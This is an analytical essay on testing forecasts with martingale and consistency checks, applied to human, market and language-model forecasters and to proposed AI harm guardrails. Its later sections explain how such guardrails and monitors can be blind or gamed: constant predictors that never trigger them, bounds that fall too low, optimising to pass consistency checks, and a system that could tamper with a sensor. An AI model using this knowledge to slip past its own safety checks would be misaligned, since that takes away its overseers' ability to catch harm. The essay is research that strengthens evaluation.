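| Dataset | Events | Observations | Movement divided by uncertainty reduction |
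|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer forecasters | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.931 |
| Betfair | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.046 |

The 3,408 volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Errors in recording beliefs are unlikely to explain this, because they would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points at a belief of 50%. Excess movement also seems to be a stable personal trait, since its correlation between the first and second halves of a year was 0.709 among people who made more forecasts than average.

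Fangraphs' forecasts moved about 7% too little. Its algorithm finds similar situations from roughly the past ten years and reports how often the team in that position won. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several possible causes, including changes in the game over those years. Another is that the algorithm stops using information that it used earlier. If it uses only the current score, it no longer distinguishes two games that reached that score by different routes, even when the route matters. They add that an algorithm that always ignored a relevant fact, such as which team was at home, would pass the test. The coarse forecaster passes for the same reason.

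Removing very small trades lowered Betfair's ratio to 1.012, but a ratio near 1 can hide errors that cancel out. In the Betfair data, prices overreacted early in matches and underreacted later. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) suggests that people often know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs but not how strong the news is. They therefore treat it as moderately strong, which makes them overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

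In one experiment, 500 participants saw a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and estimated which deck it came from. When the decks were almost alike, the card was weak evidence, and participants treated it as about twice as informative as it was. When the decks were very different, they treated it as less informative than it was.

To test the idea in markets, where nobody knows the correct probabilities, Augenblick and colleagues compared movement with uncertainty reduction at different times before the outcome. They used about 260,000 sporting events and some 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500 share index. News is usually more informative closer to the outcome. In both markets, movement was generally greater than uncertainty reduction early on and smaller near the end. Option prices moved too much until about two weeks before the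 options expired.

A harm forecaster with the same habit would raise false alarms over faint signs long before the deadline and respond too weakly to clear signs just before it. Its overall ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction could still be 1, so the evaluator should compare the two at each stage.

### Thresholds and horizons

Forecasters often predict a quantity, such as the demand for a product, instead of a probability. Foster and Stine turn such forecasts into probabilities by choosing a threshold. If the initial forecast gives demand a 75% chance of ending below 1,000 units, the later probabilities should form a martingale that starts at 75%, which they call a threshold martingale. Its expected movement is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. An evaluator can choose a different threshold for each product so that all the probabilities start at 75%, and then pool the results. A harm such as "losses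 above ten million dollars" is already a threshold event.

They also tested models that predict the winner of a basketball game from the score, updated every 15 seconds. The expected movement is 0.25, because each sequence starts at 50% before the model learns which team is at home. These are the results for 1,161 games that played no part in fitting the models:

| Model | Movement | Mean squared error |
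|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.437 | 0.1649 |
| Score and time remaining | 0.377 | 0.1598 |
| Same, with movement corrected | 0.253 | 0.1589 |

The first model treats a five-point lead in the opening minutes like a five-point lead at the end, so its forecasts move far too much early in the game. The correction in the last row uses only the second model's forecasts, so it adds no new information about the games. It gives each piece of news the same weight in every later forecast. The correction removed nearly all the excess movement but reduced the mean squared error by less than 1%, a small but statistically significant improvement.

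Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, derive inequalities for forecasts of one quantity made at several times before the target date. One of them requires that the variance of the forecasts never fall as the date approaches. This follows from the movement identity, because each stage adds the average squared revision to the variance, and a square can't be negative.

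The inequality is less demanding than the identity. It allows the slow forecaster's variance to rise from 0.000475 at stage 1 to 0.0019 at stage 2, even though the forecaster's movement accounts for only a third of the increase. It does rule out the drop in the forgetful forecaster's variance from 0.0019 to zero.

Another of their bounds limits the variance of a revision to twice its covariance with the outcome, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. For a first revision from the base rate, twice the covariance minus the variance equals the improvement in the Brier score. The informed forecaster's first revision has a variance and a covariance of 0.0019, so the score improves by 0.0019. The coin-flip forecaster's revision has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of zero, so it breaks the bound and the score worsens by 0.0001.

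Patton and Timmermann show that the latest forecast can replace the outcome in their bounds when the outcome is not available. In tests on the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of growth and inflation, their new methods detected faults that conventional tests often missed. But the coin-flip forecaster passes when the latest forecast is used, because the covariance between its first revision and its own latest estimate is 0.0001, well within the bound. Patton and Timmermann acknowledge that someone could construct perfect forecasts of an artificial series unrelated to the real one, and that the tests that need no outcomes would not detect this.

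Augenblick and Rabin say the same of their test, which will not reject a person who updates correctly on signals from a different process than the one the evaluator has in mind. They also see an advantage in tolerating missed signals, because a rational person can fail to notice something. They make an exception for glaring evidence, but the test can't show whether the evidence was glaring.

If every forecast starts at 2% and none moves, the evaluator knows without any outcomes that the forecaster has not separated one run from another. Movement shows only that the forecaster is reacting to something, which may have nothing to do with the harm. Suppose a forecaster picks 500 of the 10,000 runs at random, then raises its forecast to 21% for those and lowers it to 1% for the rest. Its forecasts have the same distribution as the informed forecaster's, so its movement is also 0.0019, and no statistic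 calculated from the pooled forecasts alone can distinguish the two. However, about 10 of its 500 runs will end in harm, compared with 105 of the informed forecaster's.

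## Are language models that update coherently also more accurate?

Nobody is likely to build a forecaster that picks 500 runs at random. Real forecasters use evidence, and those who contradict themselves may also tend to use it badly. Consistency could therefore be a useful guide to accuracy in practice, even though it doesn't guarantee accuracy. Researchers have tested this mainly on language models, which can answer thousands of forecasting questions cheaply.

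In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give a practical reason to use consistency checks. Nobody can score a forecast about 2028 until 2028. Testing a model on past events is quicker, but its training data may contain the answers. Consistency checks avoid both problems, so the researchers built a set of 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

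There is also a mathematical argument that removing contradictions makes forecasts more accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. Whoever wins, the squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Lowering both forecasts to 50% reduces the total to 0.50. In general, moving contradictory forecasts of this kind to the nearest consistent ones reduces the total squared error whatever the outcome. The reduction may be small, though, and in this case the corrected forecasts give no information about who will win.

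### Consistency between related questions

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasts against ten rules that link the probabilities of related events at a single time. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The forecasters were eight language models, with and without instructions to reason step by step. For each set of related questions, the researchers measured the contradiction both by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts and by a statistical distance from consistent forecasts.

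They then correlated the average violation with the Brier score. Both are better when lower, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The table gives four of the ten rules and the aggregate of all ten:

| Rule | Market questions, profit | Market questions, distance | News questions, profit | News questions, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
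| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| All ten rules | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The aggregate correlations are substantial. For comparison, the models' error rates on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Paleka and colleagues also left out every forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because including them would have unfairly favoured their hypothesis. They caution that they tested few forecasters and attribute part of the correlation to better models being better at both tasks.

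The rule in the fourth row is the martingale property for one yes-or-no piece of evidence, such as the warning sign. The forecaster states in advance the probability it would give if the evidence appeared and if it did not, so the test involves no actual revision. Of the ten rules, this one is closest to the consistency check on harm forecasts. Its correlation with accuracy ranged from −0.11 to 0.77, depending on the questions and the measure.

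Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, including this one. They expect that passing many different checks is hard without a consistent model of the world, but a consistent model can be wrong. For example, the constant forecaster could treat the harm and the warning sign as independent, giving probabilities of 2% for the harm, 5% for the sign, 0.1% for both and 6.9% for at least one. These figures satisfy all ten rules because they come from a proper probability distribution, but the harm and the sign actually occur together in 1.05% of runs.

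### Making forecasts consistent after the fact

Paleka and colleagues found that making a language model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Their tool, ArbitrageForecaster, puts several related questions to a model and replaces its answers with the consistent ones that a trader would use to bet against it. They applied the tool to GPT-4o-mini up to four times in succession. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other rules.

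Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give an example of how making forecasts consistent can make one of them less accurate. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible because any win by five is also a win by at least one. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% and 45%. Both are improvements if the true chances are 50% and 40%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the adjustment makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right, although the pair is closer to the truth overall.

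They compared several ways to adjust the forecasts of GPT-5.1, a model that they allowed to search the web. The test set had 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from public datasets, with equal weight for the two groups. At the start, the probabilities that the model gave to an event and its opposite missed a total of 100% by about 22 percentage points (the root mean square). Four of the methods had these effects:

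| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of the rule that exclusive outcomes sum to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model | +4.0% | −100% |

Of the two methods that removed every violation, one gave the smallest gain in accuracy and the other reduced accuracy. The trained model had the best Brier score, though it left some violations in place. It had access to the reasoning behind each forecast. Without that reasoning, its improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the gain seems to come from combining evidence that the first model found while working on separate questions.

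Some checks have also become too easy to be informative. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measured whether language models gave sensible probabilities to mutually exclusive outcomes and to chains of outcomes that imply one another. Most models did very well on both, so there is little variation in their scores to correlate with accuracy.

### Consistency over time

He et al. compared their Martingale Score, which is the regression slope, with accuracy. They used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, disputes from r/ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite others to change their opinions), and decisions on whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. Six models answered under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to think critically, and instructions to argue only for what they already believed. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy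 of themselves. Each combination covered more than 100 questions.

A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. Its probabilities correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each rated about 20 problems. But GPT-4o was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the "beliefs" in the regression depend partly on how one-sided reasoning affects GPT-4o.

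These are the scores, averaged over the 18 combinations of model and instructions:

| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| ChangeMyView | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper acceptance | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A score of 0.04 means that if two estimates differ by 10 percentage points at one step, the gap tends to grow by 0.4 points at the next. These increases can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Independent errors in GPT-4o's readings cannot explain this, because they would lower the slope. In debates about forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

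On the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a score near zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 to one above 0.25. He and colleagues also found the association in regressions that controlled for confounders such as the model, the instructions and the reasoning method. They acknowledge that they did not show it for paper acceptance, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard for judging accuracy. The ChangeMyView disputes have no correct answers, so the evidence on accuracy comes from only one of the three domains, the forecasting questions.

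A Brier score of 0.25 requires no skill, because a model can get it by answering 50% to every forecasting question. Such a model would never update, yet it would score better than the more entrenched models in the study. He et al. do not discuss models that never update, which could get a perfect zero on their entrenchment measure, as shown earlier. Their mathematical justification for the measure requires a model's first answers to differ between questions, but does not require those answers ever to change.

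They compare reasoning methods and conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall, but they also find that estimates change much less in a debate than in step-by-step reasoning. The lower entrenchment score may therefore reflect better use of evidence or just less movement. The result for DeepSeek R1 is more convincing because it was significantly less entrenched than the other models and its revisions were more likely to go towards the correct answer.

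He and colleagues describe the link between entrenchment and inaccuracy on forecasting questions as causal. Their closest evidence to an experiment comes from instructing models to argue only for their existing beliefs. This increased entrenchment on forecasting questions, and across the study, reasoning under this instruction did not bring estimates closer to the truth. But under this instruction the model is supposed to ignore opposing evidence, which could reduce accuracy and raise the entrenchment score without one causing the other. Lowering the score by some other means therefore might not make the model more accurate.

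### Models that react too much

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found the opposite error in a different setting. Five language models chose experiments in batches, for example by selecting protein variants or reaction conditions to test, and received the results of each batch before choosing the next. The results came from seven existing datasets, so the researchers could compare the models with published statistical methods.

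A second model read the first model's reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each component was to belong to the best combination. These estimates correlated at 0.76 with beliefs inferred from the experiments the first model chose. The study applied both the slope check and the Augenblick–Rabin movement test. In all three versions of the prompt, which gave the models different amounts of chemical information, the slopes were negative and the beliefs moved too much, both signs of overreaction. The first revision was about three times as large as later ones.

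The study also shows that uncorrected checks can mislead. The researchers simulated a perfectly rational agent and added random reading errors to its beliefs. The ordinary slope was −0.035, significantly different from zero, so an evaluator would have wrongly concluded that the agent overreacted. After the correction for reading errors described earlier, the slope was 0.002 and no longer significant.

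All five models overreacted to a similar degree on every dataset in this analysis, but their success varied widely. With full chemical information, language models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets and fell short of it on others. Because the overreaction was roughly the same everywhere, it is unlikely to explain much of that variation.

The study attributes the poor results mainly to the models' choice of experiments. The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning records, but kept picking candidates similar to those they had already seen. A model could draw the correct conclusion from every result and still miss the best candidate if it never tested anything similar. The study notes that satisfying the martingale property is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to optimise well.

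### A stable forecast can hide a loss

Zhou and colleagues studied a forecast that is accurate by definition and still leaves out what a decision-maker needs. A language model working on a mathematics problem sometimes reaches the right answer and then reasons its way to a wrong one. Someone who has to decide whether to stop it could consult two probabilities:

Φₜ = the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues

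πₜ = the probability that the answer it would give now is correct

Zhou and colleagues call these the verdict and the commitment. The verdict is Φₜ = E[Y | Fₜ], where Y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The proof from the first section applies unchanged, so E[Φₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Φₜ. An exact forecast of final correctness already accounts for the effect of further reasoning, so it has no predictable drift whether that reasoning helps or hurts. A stable forecast is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

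The commitment can drift. When the reasoning ends, the current answer is the final answer, so the two probabilities meet. Hence

πₜ − Φₜ = −(expected total change in π from now to the end)

If the difference is positive, continuing to reason is expected to reduce the model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give an example of two chains of reasoning that each have a 50% chance of ending correctly. The answer available now has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now would therefore raise expected accuracy in the first and lower it in the second, even though the forecast of final correctness is the same for both.

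To measure the difference, they ran a small version of DeepSeek R1 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and asked for its current answer at regular intervals. They selected all 379 reasoning chains in which the model gave a correct answer within the first half of its token budget, without looking at how the chains ended. From the first correct answer in each chain, they let the model continue four times. Every continuation started from a correct answer, so any drop in accuracy came from continuing. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 5.2.

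All the losses occurred at 31 of the 379 points, and all four continuations kept the correct answer at the other 348. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended wrong, new continuations kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other 367. An exact forecast at those 12 points would have been low from the start and shown no downward trend on average.

Zhou and colleagues also produced the reverse case by inserting a false correction into the reasoning at 90 points. When the model had to answer immediately afterwards, it was right 32.2% of the time. When it continued reasoning, it ended up right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false correction. A forecast of final correctness would barely have moved, even though the model's immediate answers had become much less accurate.

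They did not study forecasts of harm, but the same comparison should apply there. In the running example, halting a run always prevents the harm, so the operator needs only one probability. Suppose instead that an agent is halfway through moving a database, and the forecast risk of data loss if it continues stays at 2%. With that same forecast, the operator should halt the agent if stopping now carries a 0.5% risk of data loss, but let it continue if stopping carries a 6% risk.

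### Why the correlation and the gap can coexist

A correlation depends on which forecasters are in the sample. Take five versions of the slow forecaster, which read the warning sign and differ only in the share of the full update that they make at stage 1, and compare them with the coarse and coin-flip forecasters:

| Forecaster | Slope | Brier score at stage 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates 100% of the way | 0 | 0.01770 |
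| Updates 80% of the way | 0.25 | 0.01778 |
| Updates 60% of the way | 0.67 | 0.01800 |
| Updates 40% of the way | 1.5 | 0.01838 |
| Updates 20% of the way | 4 | 0.01892 |
| Coarse | 0 | 0.01930 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 0.01970 |

The correlation between slope and Brier score is about 0.1 across all seven, but 0.98 among the first five. An evaluator who had seen only those five would reasonably treat the slope as a very good substitute for accuracy.

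The language models in these studies probably resemble the first five more than the last two. Their developers trained them to be useful across many tasks, and nobody designed them to keep their forecasts fixed or to ignore a particular kind of evidence. They differ mainly in how badly they update, so a measure of bad updating can also rank them by accuracy. This explanation is an inference, since none of the studies deliberately included forecasters that were consistent but uninformative.

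General ability can also produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy by improving both. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, gave language models pieces of evidence and compared the change in their probabilities with the change that Bayes' theorem requires, given the models' other probabilities. Their coherence coefficient is the correlation between the actual and required changes. Across five families of models, it rose with model size (a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the number of parameters) and with scores on four of six general benchmarks. The largest models had about 15 billion parameters, so the trend may not extend to today's leading systems.

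The coefficient measures whether updates follow the right pattern, so a model can score well even if its updates are the wrong size. One of the best models scored 0.74, though its updates were on average less than half as large as they should have been. Imran and colleagues also considered an uninformative model that gives every option the same probability. Such a model gets a perfect score on a coherence measure that counts only errors, but it gets no score on their coefficient, because a correlation is undefined when one of the quantities never varies.

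### Training or selecting on the check

The correlations come from models that were not developed to pass these tests. He et al. suggest training models to optimise the Martingale Score and checking whether the Brier score also improves. Paleka et al. warn that a model could learn during training to satisfy consistency measures without forecasting any better. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

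A model that never revises its answers has the lowest possible penalty on the martingale check, so training on the penalty alone would not reward it for learning anything about the harm. Whether a real model would stop revising its answers depends on its starting point and the rest of its training, and none of these studies has tested this with harm forecasts.

Selecting forecasters by slope has a similar effect, even without training. If an evaluator picks the forecaster in the table of seven whose slope is closest to zero, the most accurate forecaster ties with the two least accurate, and in a finite sample chance would decide between them. If the candidates were versions of one language model, this rule would also favour versions whose forecasts hardly change, which an evaluator could easily mistake for good judgement.

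Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained a language model for a kind of coherence over time. They first asked a model with 8 billion parameters to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one sequence, so that it could see its earlier answers. No new facts arrive between answers, so the average probabilities should stay the same, but they drifted for roughly the first five answers and then settled.

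Kim and colleagues reduced the drift in two ways, by putting five of the model's own independent answers into the prompt and by fine-tuning the model with a penalty for drifting. They report better calibration and no loss of accuracy. So training for coherence need not damage a model, but their result does not show that coherence brings new knowledge. The five answers removed most of the early drift, even though they contained only what the model had produced itself.

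Yuan and colleagues got a clear gain in accuracy with a training objective that included outcomes. The objective gave roughly equal weight to the Brier score on resolved questions, consistency, and closeness to the original forecasts. A model that answered 50% to everything could satisfy some of the consistency rules but would do badly on the other two parts.

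## What do AI systems built to predict harm guarantee about their estimates?

Some researchers design harm forecasters as guardrails that estimate the risk of an AI system's next action or answer and block it if the risk is too high. Three such designs have mathematical guarantees that cover more than consistency. But each guarantee is relative to something the designers supply, such as a set of theories, a dataset or a simplified description of the agent's situation. If a warning sign is missing from that input, the forecast can miss the danger even though the guarantee holds.

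### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues imagine a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data equally well. One of them is right, and no one knows which. If the experts vote on the risk of an action, the others may outvote the one who is right. But the highest estimate on the committee can't be lower than the true risk, because the correct expert's estimate is among them.

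Real theories differ in plausibility, so Bengio and colleagues weight each theory τ by its posterior probability given the data D:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(τ) is the prior, the weight the theory has before any data arrive, and P(D | τ) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. For a situation and proposed action x, the cautious theory τ̃ is the one with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(H | x, τ, D)

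If τ* is the true theory, then after enough data

P(H | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H | x, τ̃, D)

The proof assumes independent observations from one source and a true theory with a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior. From then on, a rival theory can have a larger product of posterior and predicted harm only if it predicts more harm than the true theory. The theory with the largest product therefore predicts at least as much harm as the true theory.

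The proposition does not specify how much data is enough, but Bengio and colleagues show that each observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's weight, relative to a rival's, by an average of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Suppose that under the rival theory in the running example, the warning sign means nothing and every run has a 2% risk. The average gain is then 0.01914 per run, which is also the informed forecaster's resolution under the logarithmic score. Outcomes favour a theory that uses a warning sign faster when the sign reveals more about the harm.

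An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case the paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × P(τ*). The proof uses Ville's inequality, as Vovk's betting game did. To bound the risk, the method ranks the theories from most to least probable and shortlists each one that holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), the highest risk on the shortlist is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least the true risk at every step and for every action.

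Suppose the theory that uses the sign has a prior of 10%, and the theory that ignores it has 90%. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Before any data arrive, both theories are on the shortlist, so the bound for a run with the sign is 21%. The prior-weighted average of the two theories' estimates would be only 3.9%.

This bound would fail a consistency check. Both theories give 2% at stage 0. At stage 1 the bound rises to 21% in runs with the sign and stays at 2% in the others, where the theory that ignores the sign gives the higher estimate. The average at stage 1 is 0.05 × 21% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.95%, so the rise is predictable. This is not a flaw, because the bound is meant to be an upper limit, not a best estimate. But an evaluator who applied the check would reject the bound and accept the constant forecaster.

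### When the bound is too low

Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can go wrong if the true theory has zero prior probability. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only candidate theories give heads a 90% or a 10% chance, with equal priors. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. Suppose also that heads represents harm. Whenever tails are ahead by two, the 10% theory is 81 times as probable as the other, which is enough to make it the "cautious" theory. The bound on the risk of harm is then 10%, although the true risk is 50%.

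What the guarantee covers depends on whether the data include the warning sign. If they record only the flag and the outcome, then "5% with the flag, 1% without" is a true theory of those data. The guarantee holds, but it bounds only the risk given the flag, not the 21% risk in the 500 runs with the sign.

If the data record the sign but no candidate theory connects it with harm, the guarantee no longer applies. With independent data, the posterior settles on the candidate closest to the truth. If the candidates are the flag theory and one that always predicts 2%, the posterior settles on the flag theory, and the bound for runs with the sign approaches 5% and stays there as the system observes more runs.

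Records of harm can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm occurs with a theory of when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights do not change. If the sensor fails, the theory about the sensor fits the data better. With a small enough α, both theories will probably stay on the shortlist until the first failure. The system could then avoid tampering with the sensor, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

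Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features increase its average payout. If a payout exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. The agent has up to 25 pulls and favours levers with high expected payouts. It starts by giving equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists, which always include the true one, so the experiment does not test what happens when the true list is missing.

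Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on α. With α near 0, the guardrail overestimated the risks and rejected almost every lever, which kept both explosions and rewards low. With α near 1, it rarely rejected a lever, and explosions were frequent. With intermediate values of α, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

For 95% confidence, the guarantee here requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At much larger values of α, the bound was still at or above the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for levers with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave a bound that was too low. The high overall success rate came from the less dangerous levers, where a mistake would have mattered less.

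Even a guardrail given the true risks did badly when it allowed a 10% risk on each pull. Over 25 pulls at that risk, the chance of an explosion is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

### A predictor trained towards a posterior

Nobody can compute exact posteriors over all plausible theories of the world, so a practical system would have to approximate them with a neural network. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for such a network, the Scientist AI predictor, which would answer questions about the world with probabilities. They want to prevent it from choosing answers for their effects, for example by understating a risk so that an operator approves an action.

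Their training target is

Pₙ(·) = P₀(· | Dₙ)

the posterior that follows from a prior P₀ and a fixed dataset Dₙ of n records. The dataset states something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, the result of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else enters as a claim that a particular source made, and the predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The training objective J is zero only if every answer equals the posterior's. Training must not reward or penalise the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers.

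A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. Let Q be the predictor and c the circumstances. The guardrail calculates

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release the answer) − logit Q(H | c, withhold it)

and counts negative values as zero. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer if Δ reaches a threshold, which the paper also calls α. If releasing an answer would raise the risk from 1% to 21%, Δ is about 3.27. If it would raise the risk from 2% to 3%, Δ is about 0.42. A threshold of 1 would therefore block the larger increase and allow the smaller one. The same comparison can vet an agent's proposed actions against a safe default.

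The safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm, over a whole deployment, by more than a set limit compared with never answering. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The predictors that could exist before training can be grouped into narrow bands with similar values of J. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the band where that share is largest. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous predictors within any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

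The theorem follows almost directly from these definitions, so the strength of its guarantee depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly passes 100 critical messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They add that the theorem does not assume independence, and that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice.

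### A guardrail that never fires

A constant predictor makes all 10,000 of those errors at once, without any coordination. If it puts the risk of harm at 2% in all circumstances, then

Δ = logit 2% − logit 2% = 0

and the guardrail never fires at any threshold above zero. (At a threshold of exactly zero it withholds every answer.) The same is true if the predictor always says 50%, or even 99%.

A predictor that responds to evidence can have the same defect. The coarse forecaster's estimate depends on the flag but not on whether the guardrail releases an answer, so its Δ is zero with or without the flag.

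The paper's separate condition, consequence-invariance, is meant to capture a predictor's indifference to outcomes. Roughly, if two possible futures are indistinguishable under the prior, swapping them must not change the predictor's answers. A predictor that steered events towards one of them would violate the condition. Bengio and colleagues point out that constant predictors satisfy it. Like the consistency check, it rules out a particular fault but doesn't require the predictor to have any information about the harm.

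Constant predictors may also make R large. Bengio and colleagues note that starting training with all predictions near 50% can make false reassurance rarer, because it requires a low estimate of harm. That would help a guardrail that acts on the estimate itself. But their rule acts on the difference between two estimates, which is close to zero when both are near 50%, so an untrained predictor used to vet the chatbot's messages would let nearly all of them through. If the chatbot was harmful, most predictors in the starting band could count as dangerous, R could be close to 1, and the theorem would guarantee very little. This is an inference from their definitions, and it depends on what the guardrail controls.

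Training should not leave the predictor constant, because the loss J is above zero for any predictor that differs from the posterior, and a minimum share of the training questions must concern harm. Suppose that the dataset is rich enough for the posterior probability of harm to be 21% with the sign and 1% without it, and that J is the average squared distance from the posterior. On these questions the constant forecaster's loss is 0.0019, which equals the resolution it lacks. The coarse forecaster's loss is 0.0016, and the informed forecaster's is zero.

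The paper also proves that confident errors disappear if training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask in deployment. For any small ρ, an estimate is a confident error if it is below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. With ρ at 10%, the constant forecaster makes this error in every run with the sign, because its estimate of 2% is below 5% and the posterior of 21% is above 10%.

If training succeeds, a constant estimate can therefore remain only where the posterior itself is constant, which happens if nothing in the dataset or the prior links the sign to harm. The posterior then gives 2% with or without the sign, and a predictor that outputs 2% has no loss. Bengio and colleagues leave this problem open. They exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior reflects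 the relevant hazards. Their definition of a dangerous predictor uses Pₙ to measure the risk, so it does not count a real hazard that Pₙ misses.

A guardrail could approve too many small risks even if its posterior identified every hazard. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and each of ten answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.3. The guardrail would release all ten, and if their effects added up, the risk would rise from 2% to about 29%. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that a guardrail using the posterior itself keeps the total risk within the limit. They say someone must check or assume this for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

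### A Markov chain over simplified states

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes working software with a narrower task. ProbGuard learns from recorded runs of an agent to estimate the chance that the current run will stay safe. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another to build a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 steps, so the estimated probability of that transition is 16.85%.

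A dangerous transition may be possible yet never occur in the recorded runs. ProbGuard can allow for this by adding one imaginary occurrence to the count of every transition that the expert's rules permit. If the agent leaves a state 20 times and has three permitted next states, a next state that never occurred gets a probability of 1/23, or about 4.3%, instead of zero. Wang and colleagues left this correction out of the driving tests because their guarantee would then have required an impractical amount of data.

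Let h(s) be the probability that the chain ever reaches an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise

h(s) = Σ P̂(s′ | s) × h(s′)

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and P̂ is the learned transition probability. The right-hand side is the expected next estimate, so the exact estimates have the martingale property within the learned chain, whatever the chain leaves out. On real runs, a consistency check could still fail if the learned transition probabilities are wrong or if the agent's earlier history matters.

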